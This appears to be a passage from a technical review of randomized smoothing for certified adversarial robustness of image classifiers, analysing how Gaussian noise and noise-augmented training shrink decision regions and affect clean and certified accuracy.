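Two inputs have B = +1. One has A = +0.1 and label +1, and the other has A = −0.1 and label −1, so they are 0.2 apart and their midpoint is 0.1 from each. A classifier that got both right with a certified radius above 0.1 would have to return two different classes at the midpoint. No classifier, smoothed or not, can do this, and the same holds for the pair with B = −1. In each pair, the input where B agrees with the label is four times as common as the other. The highest possible certified accuracy at any radius above 0.1 is therefore 80%, and the noise-trained vote achieves it at every radius up to 1.

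A classifier could be right on every clean input by following B everywhere except in a tiny region around each of the rarer inputs, and the common inputs would keep a radius of almost 0.2. Beyond 0.2 this fails too, because the ball around each common input then contains the rarer one. A classifier with 80% certified accuracy at such a radius therefore has a clean accuracy of exactly 80%. Recovering the 20 points that the noise-trained vote loses at σ = 1 would require a smaller radius, whatever the training or voting scheme. Smoothing can also lose more accuracy than robustness requires, though it doesn't in this example.

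The conflict also appears in the vote shares. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, show that when two inputs are a distance α apart, the probability of any given answer on one noisy copy differs between them by at most

2Φ(α/2σ) − 1.

For α = 0.2 and σ = 1 this is 8 percentage points. An attacker who moves an input by 0.2 can shift at most that share of the votes, and for the same reason a real class difference of that size can shift no more. A base classifier that treats the two classes alike can therefore give the correct class at most 54% of the votes on both inputs, and the sign of A reaches this limit.

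### Gaussian blurring can be undone in theory

Adding Gaussian noise to every input convolves the distribution of clean inputs with a Gaussian. In principle, this loses no information about the distribution, because two different clean distributions never produce the same noisy one. Tachella and Davies (2026) explain why in *Self-Supervised Learning from Noisy and Incomplete Data*. Any distribution can be written as a sum of waves, using its characteristic function, and Gaussian noise multiplies the wave of frequency u by exp(−σ²u²/2). This factor is never zero, so dividing by it recovers the clean distribution.

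A noisy copy still loses class information because, as Lu, Wu and Yu (2025) point out in *Stochastic Forward–Backward Deconvolution*, the blur is reversible for the distribution but not for individual samples. Someone could know exactly how often A is +0.1 and how often it is −0.1, and still not know which value lies behind a particular noisy copy. The Bayes error already assumes complete knowledge of the distribution, so recovering the distribution does not lower it.

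In practice even the distribution is very hard to recover, because dividing by a tiny number magnifies every error in the data. Let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch, between two noisy distributions. Lu and colleagues prove that the wave of frequency u in the two clean distributions can differ by up to

exp(σ²u²/2) √(2D).

At σ = 1, the exponential factor is 1.6 for u = 1, about 270,000 for u = 5 and 5 × 10²¹ for u = 10. The noise therefore preserves broad features of the distribution well but practically erases fine ones.

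Suppose A varied around 0.1y with a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of equaling it exactly. The sign of A would then be right on only 84% of clean inputs instead of 100%. Yet at σ = 1, the variance of the noisy values within each class would rise only from 1 to 1.01. Detecting a difference that small at three standard errors takes roughly 180,000 noisy examples. Telling apart two clean distributions with the same mean and variance would take many more.

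Lu and colleagues give the general rate for data with one coordinate. With n noisy examples, the squared error of the best estimate of the clean density shrinks as 1/(log n)², compared with n^(−4/5) for clean examples. Cutting the error to a quarter of its value at 10,000 examples takes about 57,000 clean examples or 100 million noisy ones. *Robust Learnability of Sample-Compressible Distributions under Noisy or Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) finds that its bound on the number of examples can grow exponentially with the noise variance. These rates assume little about the data, and real images have structure that a model can exploit. Still, *Learning Clean Generative Processes from Noisy Measurements* (2026) reports a CIFAR-10 setting where pushing the generated images beyond the quality of the noisy training data made them worse, even though it proves that the clean distribution is recoverable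 under mild conditions.

### Fresh noise and noise added once

Lu and colleagues study noise added to images only once, for example to keep private or copyrighted pictures out of a model. The clean images are then unavailable, and every pass through the training data uses the same noisy copies. They got good results on CIFAR-10 only by including some clean images. With 4% clean images, their generator reached a Fréchet inception distance (a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, where lower is better) of 6.31, and with 10% it reached 3.58.

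In noise-augmented training for smoothing, by contrast, the clean images stay on disk and the program draws new noise on every pass. After 271 passes, the network has received 271 noisy versions of each training image, all with the same label, and together they determine A as precisely as the average did. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, σ = 1, and the true gap between the two class averages of A is 0.2. With fixed noise, the estimate of this gap has a standard error of 0.063, however many passes the training makes. A hundred passes with fresh noise reduce the error to 0.0063. Fresh noise also makes it much harder for a large network to memorise the noise in each example.

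Fresh noise therefore makes better use of a limited training set, but it does not change the optimal rule for classifying a noisy copy. With unlimited examples, both schemes minimise the same average loss over noisy inputs and their labels, and both lead to the best guess from one noisy copy. Even if a network could learn from its training data that A is always right, it may still do better by following B, because it has to classify each noisy copy separately at prediction time.

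## How does smoothing change the region assigned to each class?

In the two-feature example, smoothing left both sign rules unchanged because their boundaries are flat. Smoothing moves a decision boundary that is curved or has a corner, which can reduce accuracy even if the base classifier is perfect on clean inputs.

### Blurring a region and cutting it at one half

Let D be the decision region of one class. The vote share of that class at x is the part of the Gaussian cloud around x that falls inside D:

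s(x) = ∫ over D of φ_σ(x − z) dz,

where φ_σ is the density of the noise. Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, write the smoothed classifier in this form. This is the Gaussian blur described earlier, applied to a function that equals 1 inside D and 0 outside. With two classes, smoothing then cuts the blurred region at one half.

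A half-space keeps its boundary at every σ, because a point at depth t inside it has a vote share of Φ(t/σ), which is above one half whenever t > 0. If D is a slab of width w between two parallel boundaries, the share is highest in the middle, where it is 2Φ(w/2σ) − 1. This falls below one half once σ exceeds 0.74w, and the slab disappears. A right-angled corner recedes, because a point at distance t from both sides has a share of Φ(t/σ)² and stays in the region only if t > 0.545σ.

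Mathematicians use the same two steps to simulate surfaces that reduce their area as fast as possible. *A simplified threshold dynamics algorithm for isotropic surface energies* (2018) describes the method, which Merriman, Bence and Osher introduced in 1992, and states that to leading order the boundary moves in proportion to its mean curvature. In terms of the noise level, light noise moves a boundary by about

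(σ²/2)(κ₁ + κ₂ + … + κ_{d−1}),

where each κ is the curvature in one direction along the boundary, that is, 1 divided by the radius of the circle that fits it best. The boundary moves towards the side it curves around. Because the sum runs over d − 1 directions, very slight curvature can add up. Consider a boundary in 3,072 dimensions that curves with a radius of 1,000 in every direction, when the whole cube of valid images is only 55 across from corner to corner. At σ = 0.5 it moves by about 0.38, more than half the certified radius of 0.64 in the earlier example.

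### A class that fills a ball

Suppose one class fills a ball of radius r and a second class fills the space outside it. In high dimensions, the noise has length about σ√d and is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance. A noisy copy of a point at distance ρ from the centre therefore lands about √(ρ² + σ²d) from the centre. The first class's smoothed region is roughly a ball of radius √(r² − σ²d), and it vanishes once σ√d exceeds r.

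With d = 3,072 and r = 10, this happens at σ ≈ 0.18. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, note that the exact vote share follows from a chi-square distribution, which gives:

| σ | Vote share at the centre | Radius of the smoothed region |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | over 99.99% | 8.3 |
| 0.15 | over 99.99% | 5.6 |
| 0.17 | over 99.99% | 3.3 |
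| 0.175 | 99.2% | 2.4 |
| 0.18 | 57.6% | 0.7 |
| 0.185 | 2.6% | none |

As σ increases, the vote at the centre shows almost no sign that it is about to flip. It is nearly unanimous for one class at σ = 0.17 and nearly unanimous for another at σ = 0.19.

An attacker who starts at the centre has to move the input by 10 to reach the boundary. Spread evenly, that is a change of 0.18 in every pixel value, or 46 steps on the 0–255 scale. The base classifier is already correct at the centre and robust there to a distance of 10, so smoothing at σ = 0.19 makes the answer wrong without being needed for robustness. The certificate is also far too conservative. With 100,000 votes, the certified radius at the centre is capped at 3.81σ. It reaches about 0.65 at σ = 0.172, then falls to zero before σ rises by another 0.01.

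The noisy inputs still contain the class information. Suppose that all inputs of the first class lie at the centre, and that inputs of the second, equally common class lie in random directions at a distance of 20. At σ = 0.2, noisy copies of the first class land about 11 from the centre and those of the second about 23. Noise-augmented training would place the boundary between these distances, and the vote would then be right on both classes. Even at σ = 1, the best rule is wrong on fewer than 1% of noisy copies. It assigns the first class a ball of radius 57, and the certified radius at the centre is about 2.4. The original ball of radius 10 fails because the base classifier was not trained on noise and its boundary suits only clean inputs.

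### Theorems on shrinking and vanishing

Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) proved general results of this kind in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*. They follow one class at a time while the base classifier stays fixed. With c classes, the winning class must have a vote share of at least 1/c, so they define the smoothed region as all points where the class reaches that share. This region may include points where another class has a larger share, but if it disappears, the class cannot win anywhere.

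Their first results concern bounded regions, those that fit inside a ball. Let R be the radius of the smallest ball that contains every point the base classifier assigns to the class, including any separate pieces. In two or more dimensions:

- The smallest enclosing ball shrinks if σ > R√c / √(2(d − 1)).
- The region vanishes if σ > R√c / √d.

The proof replaces the region with its enclosing ball, which cannot lower the vote shares. The vote share for a ball is highest at its centre, so if the share there is below 1/c, it is below 1/c everywhere. The remaining step is to bound the chi-square probability at the centre.

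Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary. With two classes a ball shrinks at every σ above zero, however small. With more than two, light noise can enlarge the generous region, because points just outside the boundary still have a share near one half, which is more than 1/c. In high dimensions the vanishing condition is also loose. For the ball of radius 10 in 3,072 dimensions, the exact level at which the share at the centre falls to 1/c is much lower:

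| Classes c | Region certain to vanish above, by the theorem | Share at the centre reaches 1/c at |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | σ = 0.26 | σ = 0.180 |
| 10 | σ = 0.57 | σ = 0.183 |
| 1,000 | σ = 5.7 | σ = 0.188 |

The theorem's √c therefore greatly exaggerates how much extra classes protect a region. The vote share at the centre drops so steeply that the required share hardly matters. The usual certification procedure is even stricter, because it requires a share above one half regardless of the number of classes.

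In higher dimensions, a ball of fixed radius vanishes at a smaller σ. For a radius of 1 and two classes, Mohapatra and colleagues calculate that this critical σ falls from 0.651 in 3 dimensions to 0.141 in 50. However, distances between images usually grow with the number of pixels, and if the radius grows in proportion to √d, the critical σ stays the same. Mohapatra and colleagues use this to derive a limit that holds in any dimension. Inputs with values from 0 to 1 fit in a ball of radius √d/2, so a class whose region lies inside that ball cannot be certified anywhere once σ reaches 0.708. In high dimensions, the exact critical σ for that ball is close to 0.5.

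For a region confined to the cube of valid images, the limit is much lower. The best point is the centre of the cube, and its vote share is the probability that all d noisy values stay between 0 and 1:

( 2Φ(0.5/σ) − 1 )^d.

For a mid-gray image with 3,072 values, the probability that every value in a noisy copy stays within the valid range falls below one half at σ ≈ 0.136. At σ = 0.25, one of the lower noise levels in common use, practically every noisy copy has some values outside that range. Unless the program clips those values, the vote depends almost entirely on how the base classifier labels points that are not valid images.

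The second set of theorems concerns semi-bounded regions. These extend to infinity but fit inside a half-space, like a wedge or a cone. Mohapatra and colleagues enclose such a region in a cone whose sides make an angle θ with its axis, and prove that its tip recedes under sufficiently heavy noise if

tan θ < √( (d − 1) / (2c ln(c − 1)) ).

This allows any angle up to 83.2° for CIFAR-10, 75.2° for ImageNet, and 76.7° for MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits. With two classes, ln(c − 1) is zero, so this allows every angle below 90°.

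If the region is exactly a cone, its tip recedes in proportion to σ, because enlarging a cone doesn't change its shape. For two classes, a published lower bound on the rate is √(d − 1) / (2√2 tan θ) per unit of σ, where θ is the angle between the cone's axis and its side. At θ = 45° and d = 3,072, this bound is 19.6. The true rate is about 55, because the noise perpendicular to the axis has a length of about 55σ and the tip must recede to where the cone's radius is that large. Even at θ = 89°, one degree from a flat boundary, the tip recedes by about 0.97σ.

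Some semi-bounded regions vanish under enough smoothing, although Mohapatra and colleagues state that such regions shrink but never vanish. Their claim holds for cones, where points far enough from the tip always keep their class. But their definition also covers slabs, which fit inside a half-space and extend to infinity, and a slab of width w vanishes at σ = 0.74w. The cone theorems do not apply to slabs, because no cone with θ below 90° can contain one.

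Súkeník and colleagues illustrate the effect with a small network trained without noise. Their data form a disc, and one class occupies only a narrow sector. That class's smoothed region begins to shrink noticeably at σ = 1 and has almost disappeared by σ = 4. They also built higher-dimensional versions, with a narrow cone in place of the sector, and trained these without noise too. At σ = 1, clean accuracy was 86% in 18 dimensions and 83% in 60. At σ = 2, it was 71% in 180 dimensions and 62% in 400.

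As σ grows without limit, the smoothed classifier returns the class with the largest volume in the input space, if that space is bounded. Unclipped Gaussian noise extends beyond any bounded space, so under that noise the classifier instead returns the class that occupies the largest share of directions far from the data.

### Synthetic data in which the enclosed class gains

The theorems assume a fixed base classifier, but noise-augmented training moves the classifier's boundaries before the vote moves them again. Mohapatra and colleagues constructed two one-dimensional datasets to study both effects together. In each, half of the data belong to a central class at 0. The other half belong to an outer class, with ½ − ε of all data at −a and a small share ε far away on the other side, at ka. In the first dataset, each of these three positions is the mean of a Gaussian cluster with standard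 deviation σ₀. The paper labels the classes inconsistently, as its definition of this dataset puts the outer class first, but the theorem and its proof use "class 1" for the central class.

The classifier learns the best rule for noisy inputs, and smoothing then uses the same noise level. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that if

k > 1/(2ε) − 1,

the region of the central class grows in proportion to σ². Rearranged, the condition states that the outer class has its average to the right of 0, although most of its inputs lie on the left. The few distant inputs pull the average across. Under heavy noise the class averages are almost the only information left, as the earlier approximation showed. The learned rule therefore gives the left side to the central class, including the large cluster at −a.

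This is the reverse of shrinking, because the region assigned to the class in the middle grows. Mohapatra and colleagues therefore argue that noise-augmented training only partly offsets shrinking, by enlarging compact classes, and that at high σ it can enlarge them too much. They also give a two-class example where noise leaves the optimal learned rule unchanged but smoothing still lowers accuracy.

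The second dataset is the limiting case σ₀ → 0, in which the clusters become three points. If k > e²/ε − 1 and

σ ≥ a √( k(k + 1) / ( 2 ln(2ε(k + 1)) − 2k/(k + 2) ) ),

the smoothed classifier gets the central class entirely right and the cluster at −a entirely wrong. The paper gives the gap between the two classes' accuracies as 1 − ε. The outer class still gets its distant points right, and these are 2ε of that class, so the gap is really 1 − 2ε.

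Mohapatra and colleagues report that, with data scaled to run from 0 to 1, the effect appears at σ ≈ 0.7, within the range used in practice. They do not give the ε and k behind this figure. The figure is not a threshold, because the printed formula gives about 0.54 at the smallest k the theorem allows, and the formula is only a sufficient condition.

The effect can begin at much lower noise. Let ε = 0.1 and k = 9, which satisfy the condition for the first dataset but not the stricter one for the second. On the scaled axis, the central class is at 0.1 with 50% of the data, and the outer class has 40% at 0 and 10% at 1. As σ grows, the noise-trained boundary between 0 and 0.1 moves left because the central class is more common there. The boundary passes 0 at σ ≈ 0.15. Above that, the vote at 0 goes to the central class, so clean accuracy falls from 100% to 60%.

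This loss resembles the loss of feature A. A base classifier with boundaries at 0.05 and 0.55 would still classify all three points correctly under smoothing at σ = 0.2, so the errors come from the noise-trained rule. But the points at 0 and 0.1 are so close that no classifier could get both right with a certified radius above 0.05. At radii between 0.05 and 0.45, the best possible certified accuracy is 60%. The same objection applies to the three-point theorem, whose condition on k puts the two main clusters less than 0.07 apart on the scaled axis. These datasets prove that smoothing can heavily favour one class. They are weaker evidence than the ball example that smoothing reduces accuracy more than robustness requires.

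### Lost regions and lost inputs

Mohapatra and colleagues use the mismatch between the original and smoothed regions as a proxy for lost accuracy. How well this works depends on where the inputs lie. In the ball of radius 10, noise of σ = 0.01 moves the boundary inwards by only 0.015, but more than 99% of the volume changes class because nearly all of a ball's volume in 3,072 dimensions lies just beneath its surface. If the inputs are spread evenly through the ball, nearly all of them change class too, whereas inputs at the centre keep their class until σ reaches 0.18.

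The smoothed regions also depend on where the base classifier places its boundary in areas without data. Głuch and Urbanke consider two discs of radius 1 in the plane, centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), with one class spread evenly over each. Their base classifier assigns the left disc to one class and the rest of the plane to the other, so it makes no errors. They show that once σ reaches 1.48, the smoothed classifier returns the second class everywhere and is wrong half the time. This is the threshold for a vertical strip containing the disc; the region assigned to the first class already vanishes at σ = 0.85. A base classifier that divides the plane along the vertical line halfway between the discs differs from the first only where there are no data, but it makes no errors before smoothing or after smoothing at any σ.

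Głuch and Urbanke argue that smoothing fails here because it ignores where the data lie. Weighting the vote by the density of the data would fix this example, but they construct another in which the weighted version also fails. In that example, the base classifier's error is exponentially small in the dimension, while the smoothed classifier's error stays above a fixed level.

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) measured curvature at boundary points close to 50 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images. At every point, the boundary curved toward the image in some directions and away from it in others. In networks with ordinary training, it tended to bend away from the image on average (negative curvature in the paper's convention). Very light noise would then push the boundary further from the image, the opposite of its effect on a ball-shaped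 region. Adversarial training made the boundaries flatter.

These results are evidence against treating the region around a typical image as a small ball, but they do not show what happens at the noise levels used for smoothing. At σ = 0.25, a noisy copy is at a distance of about 14 from the image, well beyond the nearest boundary, so the vote depends on much more than local curvature. Paiton and colleagues also compared only ordinary and adversarial training, and noise-augmented training may produce different shapes.

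A more direct approach is to count errors for each class. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) proves a bound on the error of the worst-performing class. Its training method penalises the largest eigenvalue of the smoothed classifier's confusion matrix, a table of how often inputs from each class receive each label. Mohapatra and colleagues found that smoothing makes accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet very uneven across classes. They attribute this to the geometry of the classes, but class accuracies alone cannot show whether a class's region has shrunk or the noise has hidden its distinguishing features before those of other classes.

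## When does training on noisy inputs help, and when does it hurt?

Noise-augmented training moves the class boundaries, and the smoothing vote then moves them again. The second shift can undo the first or add to it, so training on noise does not necessarily stop decision regions from shrinking, as Mohapatra and colleagues warn. Two groups have tried to work out theoretically when training on noise helps. In *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) consider only training and find a noise level above which some labelings of the training points become impossible to fit. Pal and Sulam also include the vote and let its noise level differ from the one used in training.

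### When neighbours outvote a training point

Gao and colleagues model noise-augmented training as a weighted vote among the training points. At a location x, each training point x_i votes for its own label with a weight equal to the noise density at the distance between them. For Gaussian noise, after dropping a constant that all the weights share, the weight is

exp( −‖x − x_i‖² / 2σ² ).

A training point has weight 1 at its own location. If the weights of all the other points add up to less than 1 there, it keeps its label whatever the others' labels are. The threshold is the largest σ at which this holds for every training point, so it is the σ at which, for the most crowded point x_i,

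Σ exp( −‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ² ) = 1, summed over all the other points x_j.

Below the threshold, noise-augmented training can fit every possible labeling. Above it, at least one labeling is lost: give the most crowded point one label and all the others another, and the others win the vote at its location. (The paper's proof and discussion swap the two cases in places, but the theorem has them the right way round.)

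Suppose that a point has k neighbours, all at distance r. The condition becomes k exp(−r²/2σ²) = 1, so

σ = r / √(2 ln k).

With eight neighbours evenly spaced on a circle around a ninth point, the threshold is about 0.49r. The points on the circle are less crowded than the one in the middle, so they don't lower it. The number of neighbours matters much less than their distance:

| Neighbours at distance r | Threshold σ |
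|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 2 | 0.849r |
| 8 | 0.490r |
| 100 | 0.330r |
| 49,999 | 0.215r |

A single neighbour can never outvote a point at its own location, which is why the theorem requires at least three training points.

Losing labelings hurts only if the true labeling is among them, in which case no amount of data will give a perfect fit. Gao and colleagues point out that if the true labeling remains available above the threshold, the learner has fewer candidates to choose from, which lowers the standard bound on the number of examples it needs. In real data, close neighbours mostly share a class, so many of the lost labelings would not be useful anyway. The theorem counts possible labelings and does not establish whether the true labeling for a given dataset is lost.

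The threshold is also limited because it describes a vote among stored points rather than a network. With fresh noise on every pass, this vote is the best possible rule for classifying noisy copies of a finite training set, so a network flexible enough to memorise everything would approach it. But on images the rule amounts to looking up the nearest stored picture. Two unrelated CIFAR-10 images are roughly 15 to 20 apart. If all 49,999 other training images lay 15 away from a given one, the threshold would be σ ≈ 3.2, far above the levels in common use. Three near-copies at distance 0.5 from each other would lower it to 0.42, but they would almost certainly have the same label. The threshold is therefore a poor explanation for the accuracy that image classifiers lose at σ = 0.25 or 0.5.

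### Adding the vote

The weighted vote describes the base classifier. An example with three equally common training points on a line, one class at 0 and the other at −r and +r, shows what smoothing adds. According to the table, the base classifier keeps the middle point's label up to a training noise of 0.849r.

If the smoothed classifier votes with the same noise level used in training, it starts to misclassify the middle point at a lower level, 0.662r. The noise-trained region around 0 still exists at that level, but it is too narrow to contain half of the noisy copies. If training used only very light noise, the boundaries would lie halfway between the points, and the vote would classify the middle point correctly up to a voting noise level of 0.741r.

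If the vote has to use noise of 0.7r, light training noise gives a clean accuracy of 100% and matched training noise gives 67%. The smoothing is the same in both cases, so the extra errors come from the training noise.

### Excess risk with two noise levels

Pal and Sulam call the training noise level α and the smoothing noise level β. They treat β as given, because the required certified radius determines it, and ask which α works best for that β.

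Their theory has two classes, 0 and 1. Let h(x) be the probability that a clean input x belongs to class 1. The best classifier for clean inputs, called the Bayes classifier, returns 1 wherever h(x) is at least one half. Training at noise level α replaces h with its average over the noise, and the classifier returns 1 wherever this average is at least one half. The vote then averages that classifier's answers over noise of level β and cuts at one half again. The excess risk is

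Δ(α, β) = error of the smoothed classifier on clean inputs − error of the Bayes classifier on clean inputs.

Training noise helps at a given β if some α above zero makes Δ(α, β) smaller than Δ(0, β). Δ does not measure robustness. Pal and Sulam study clean accuracy because certified accuracy cannot exceed it.

In this analysis, whether training on noisy inputs helps or hurts depends on how class 1 is laid out. The Bayes classifier may assign class 1 to several separate regions, and the interference distance measures how far apart they are. Informally, it is the average distance between the regions, but the theorems use either the smallest or the largest distance between any two.

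**Far-apart regions.** The first theorem shows that for some distributions with a large interference distance, any training noise raises the error. The informal statement covers all α and β, but the proved version requires that neither noise can reach from one region to the next. Class 1 fills a set of separate balls, and each ball shrinks as it would alone, first from the training noise and then from the smoothing vote. For the ball of radius 10 in 3,072 dimensions from the previous section, Gaussian smoothing at β = 0.1 leaves a radius of about 8.3. Training with noise at α = 0.1 before smoothing would leave about 6.2.

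**Any bounded distribution.** The second result is an upper bound on the excess risk that grows with both α and β. It fits a ball inside each region and removes an outer layer from it. The layer's thickness is a typical length of the training noise plus a typical length of the smoothing noise. An input that is still inside is so deep in its region that neither step can change its class, so the excess risk is at most the share of inputs outside these reduced balls. If the Bayes classifier is less certain within a region, the layer is thicker. (For regions of class 0, the printed formula asks for a probability above 1. By symmetry it should be the same as for class 1.)

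Pal and Sulam take the bound's growth with α as a sign that, without further assumptions about the data, nobody should expect training noise to help. This inference depends on how tight the bound is, because an upper bound can grow while the excess risk itself falls. They call the bound tight for well-separated balls, but the proof shows equality only when there is no noise at all. For the ball of radius 10, with β = 0.1 and no training noise, the bound guarantees that a ball of radius 4.5 survives, while the ball that actually survives has radius 8.3. For images in 3,072 dimensions, the layer is about 55(α + β) thick, and no ball inside the cube of valid images has a radius above 0.5, so the bound allows an excess risk of 100% unless α + β is below 0.009.

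**Close regions.** In their third theorem, Pal and Sulam use an example on a line to prove that some training noise lowers the error for certain distributions with a small interference distance.

### An example in which noisy training rescues the vote

Clean inputs are spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.25. Class 1 consists of two intervals, from −0.25 to −0.02 and from 0.02 to 0.25. The gap of width 0.04 between them belongs to class 0, as does everything outside the range of the data. Both noises are uniform here, with total widths α and β, so β = 0.93 means noise between −0.465 and 0.465.

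Without training noise, the base classifier makes no errors on clean inputs, but the smoothed classifier misclassifies 92% of inputs. Class 1 has a total length of 0.46, so it can never get more than 0.46/0.93 = 49.5% of the vote, and the smoothed classifier predicts class 0 everywhere.

Training at α = 0.1 makes the classifier label the gap as class 1, because at least 60% of the noise window around any noisy copy that lands there belongs to class 1. The class 1 region then has a length of 0.5 and gets up to 53.8% of the vote. The smoothed classifier returns class 1 for every input and is wrong only in the gap, on 8% of inputs.

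The gap is an example of the effect in Gao and colleagues' theorem, where a small group of points loses its label because neighbouring points with a different label outweigh it. They count this as a loss, but here it lowers accuracy by 8 percentage points while saving the other 92. The 8% loss is not a flaw in the training, because no classifier could do better above a certified radius of 0.01 than to misclassify the points in the gap.

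The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because both smoothed classifiers ignore their input and training noise only changes which class they always return. The general proof works the same way. It requires that the vote without training noise returns 0 everywhere, that the vote with it returns 1 almost everywhere, and that class 1 is more common. A milder case is more convincing. At β = 0.8, training noise reduces the error from 24% to 8%, because without it the vote fails near the ends of the range as well as in the gap.

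Pal and Sulam then widen the gap. Once it exceeds half of α, the noise-trained classifier predicts class 0 in the middle of the gap and is the same as the original classifier, so training with noise no longer helps. They conclude that the interference distance controls whether training noise helps.

This conclusion depends on the convolution formula, which is exact only where clean inputs are spread evenly. At the ends of the range they are not. A noisy copy that lands at 0.28 can only have come from an input between 0.23 and 0.25, all of which are class 1. The best rule therefore extends class 1 out to 0.30 on both sides, while Pal and Sulam's formula stops it at 0.25. With β = 0.93, the errors of the smoothed classifier are:

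| Gap | No training noise | α = 0.1, their formula | α = 0.1, exact best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 92% | 8% | 8% |
| 0.06 | 88% | 88% | 16% |

With the exact rule, training noise keeps some advantage until the gap between the two regions reaches 0.135. Much of the benefit comes from the outer edges, where the noise-trained classifier learns to label points that no clean input occupies. The size of the gap doesn't affect this part of the benefit.

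The approximation also affects the case α = β. With both at 0.93, the approximate formula gives class 0 everywhere and an error of 92%, while the exact rule gives an error of 8%. This example therefore doesn't show that matching the two noise levels can be the wrong choice, though the example of three points on a line does.

The first theorem has the same weakness. Its proof allows any density of inputs that is positive everywhere, but the formula for the noise-trained rule requires a uniform density. Training on noise corrected the vote for the class in the ball of radius 10, whose inputs all lay at the centre. Under this theory, training noise should only have hurt that class, because no other region was nearby.

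### Random discs, MNIST and CIFAR-10

Pal and Sulam first tested the theory on synthetic data. They drew 500 random centres in a 100 by 100 square and placed a disc of radius 10 at each one, unless the disc would come within a distance ζ of an existing disc. The discs are class 1 and the rest of the square is class 0, so ζ is the smallest allowed interference distance. They show layouts with ζ from 0 to 30 and vary the training noise from 0 to 20 at several levels of smoothing noise.

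Training noise could lower the error only when the discs were close together and β was large enough. This agrees with the theory, but the experiment computes the noise-trained classifier from a known h, so it tests the geometry and not whether a network would learn that classifier.

Class balance also changes with spacing. By a rough geometric estimate, the discs cover about half of the square at ζ = 0 but well under a quarter at ζ = 30. When the discs are far apart, class 0 is by far the more common class, and filling the space between discs would be a mistake for that reason alone. The experiment can't separate the effect of distance from that of class balance, and the proof of the third theorem uses both.

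In tests on real images, Pal and Sulam trained convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at many values of α between 0 and 1, then smoothed each network at several values of β in the same range. They used 100 noisy copies of each of the 10,000 MNIST test images and 200 of each of 4,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The MNIST network has only two outputs, so that task was presumably a two-class version. For every β they show, the best α was above zero, and it often differed from β.

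Pal and Sulam take the first finding as a hint that real classes have small interference distances, though they note that their theory does not imply this. A simpler explanation is that almost any training noise should help a network that would otherwise never see noisy images, however the classes are arranged. Pal and Sulam did not measure the interference distance of either dataset, and they say it is unclear how to do so efficiently.

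### What the assumption of perfect learning leaves out

At α = 0, perfect learning gives a classifier that is correct on clean images, but the vote depends on its predictions for noisy ones. The theory computes these predictions from h, as if the true class probabilities were defined everywhere and the network had learned them. A real network has had no noisy training examples, so its predictions on noisy images could be anything. Of the four causes of lower accuracy, the theory therefore leaves out the network's lack of noisy training examples, and correcting this is the main practical reason for training on noise.

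In one of their two extensions to imperfect learning, Pal and Sulam let the learned probabilities be off by up to η at every point. They show that for balls more than twice the noise's reach apart, the best and worst possible excess risk both still rise with α. But they hold η fixed as α changes. In practice, the errors on noisy inputs are probably largest at α = 0 and fall as training noise is added, and that improvement may easily outweigh the shrinking.

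The other extension does not hold in general. It bounds the excess risk of any learned classifier by that of the ideal one plus the share of clean inputs on which the two disagree. The smoothed answer at an input depends on the base classifier's answers at the points around it, so two base classifiers can agree on every clean input and still give different answers after smoothing. The two base classifiers for Głuch and Urbanke's discs are a counterexample because neither makes an error before smoothing, but only one still works under heavy noise.

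The two theories share a mechanism that still holds. Training noise replaces the label at each point with the majority label of the data within range of the noise. This helps the smoothed classifier's vote if the correct class is the local majority but has gaps or poorly placed outer boundaries, and hurts it if the correct class is locally outnumbered. The interference distance captures part of this, but class balance and the position of the data within each region also matter.

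### Should the two noise levels match?

The certificate is valid for any base classifier, so the formula for the certified radius includes β but not α, and users may choose α freely. In Cohen and colleagues' test, described earlier, setting α equal to β worked best.

Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds*, set out to disprove this as a general rule. They used the full CIFAR-10 test set and scored each classifier by its clean accuracy and its average certified radius, in which a misclassified image counts as zero. Their results for Gaussian noise include:

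| Training noise α | Smoothing noise β | Clean accuracy | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 77.6% | 0.429 |
| 0.331 | 0.25 | 68.0% | 0.391 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 64.2% | 0.508 |
| 0.661 | 0.50 | 56.9% | 0.526 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 45.9% | 0.492 |
| 1.323 | 1.00 | 37.7% | 0.477 |
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 47.0% | 0.531 |

Nandi and colleagues base their case partly on the last row, where lowering the smoothing noise β from 1.00 to 0.80 improved both scores of a network trained at 1.00. This shows only that β = 0.80 suits that network better than β = 1.00. Showing that unequal noise is better at β = 0.80 would require a comparison with a network trained at 0.80. If clean accuracy falls linearly between the matched results at 0.50 and 1.00, such a network would get about 53%, well above the 47% for the network trained at 1.00.

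The first six rows compare values of α at a fixed β, as Pal and Sulam's theory does. Raising α about a third above β lowered clean accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points at all three levels of β. It raised the average certified radius at β = 0.50 and lowered it at the other two levels. So training with noise well above the smoothing noise hurts clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. These rows don't test an α slightly below β. In a separate comparison, which used a training penalty for inconsistent answers across noisy copies, Nandi and colleagues kept α at 0.25 and raised β to 0.30. Clean accuracy fell from 74.4% to 72.8% and the average radius rose from 0.545 to 0.584, but again there is no network trained at 0.30 to compare with.

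*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) proves that a trivial classifier can make the average certified radius arbitrarily large and that this metric is extremely sensitive to gains on easy inputs. A higher average alongside lower clean accuracy, as at α = 0.661, may only mean that the radii grew on images the classifier already classified correctly.

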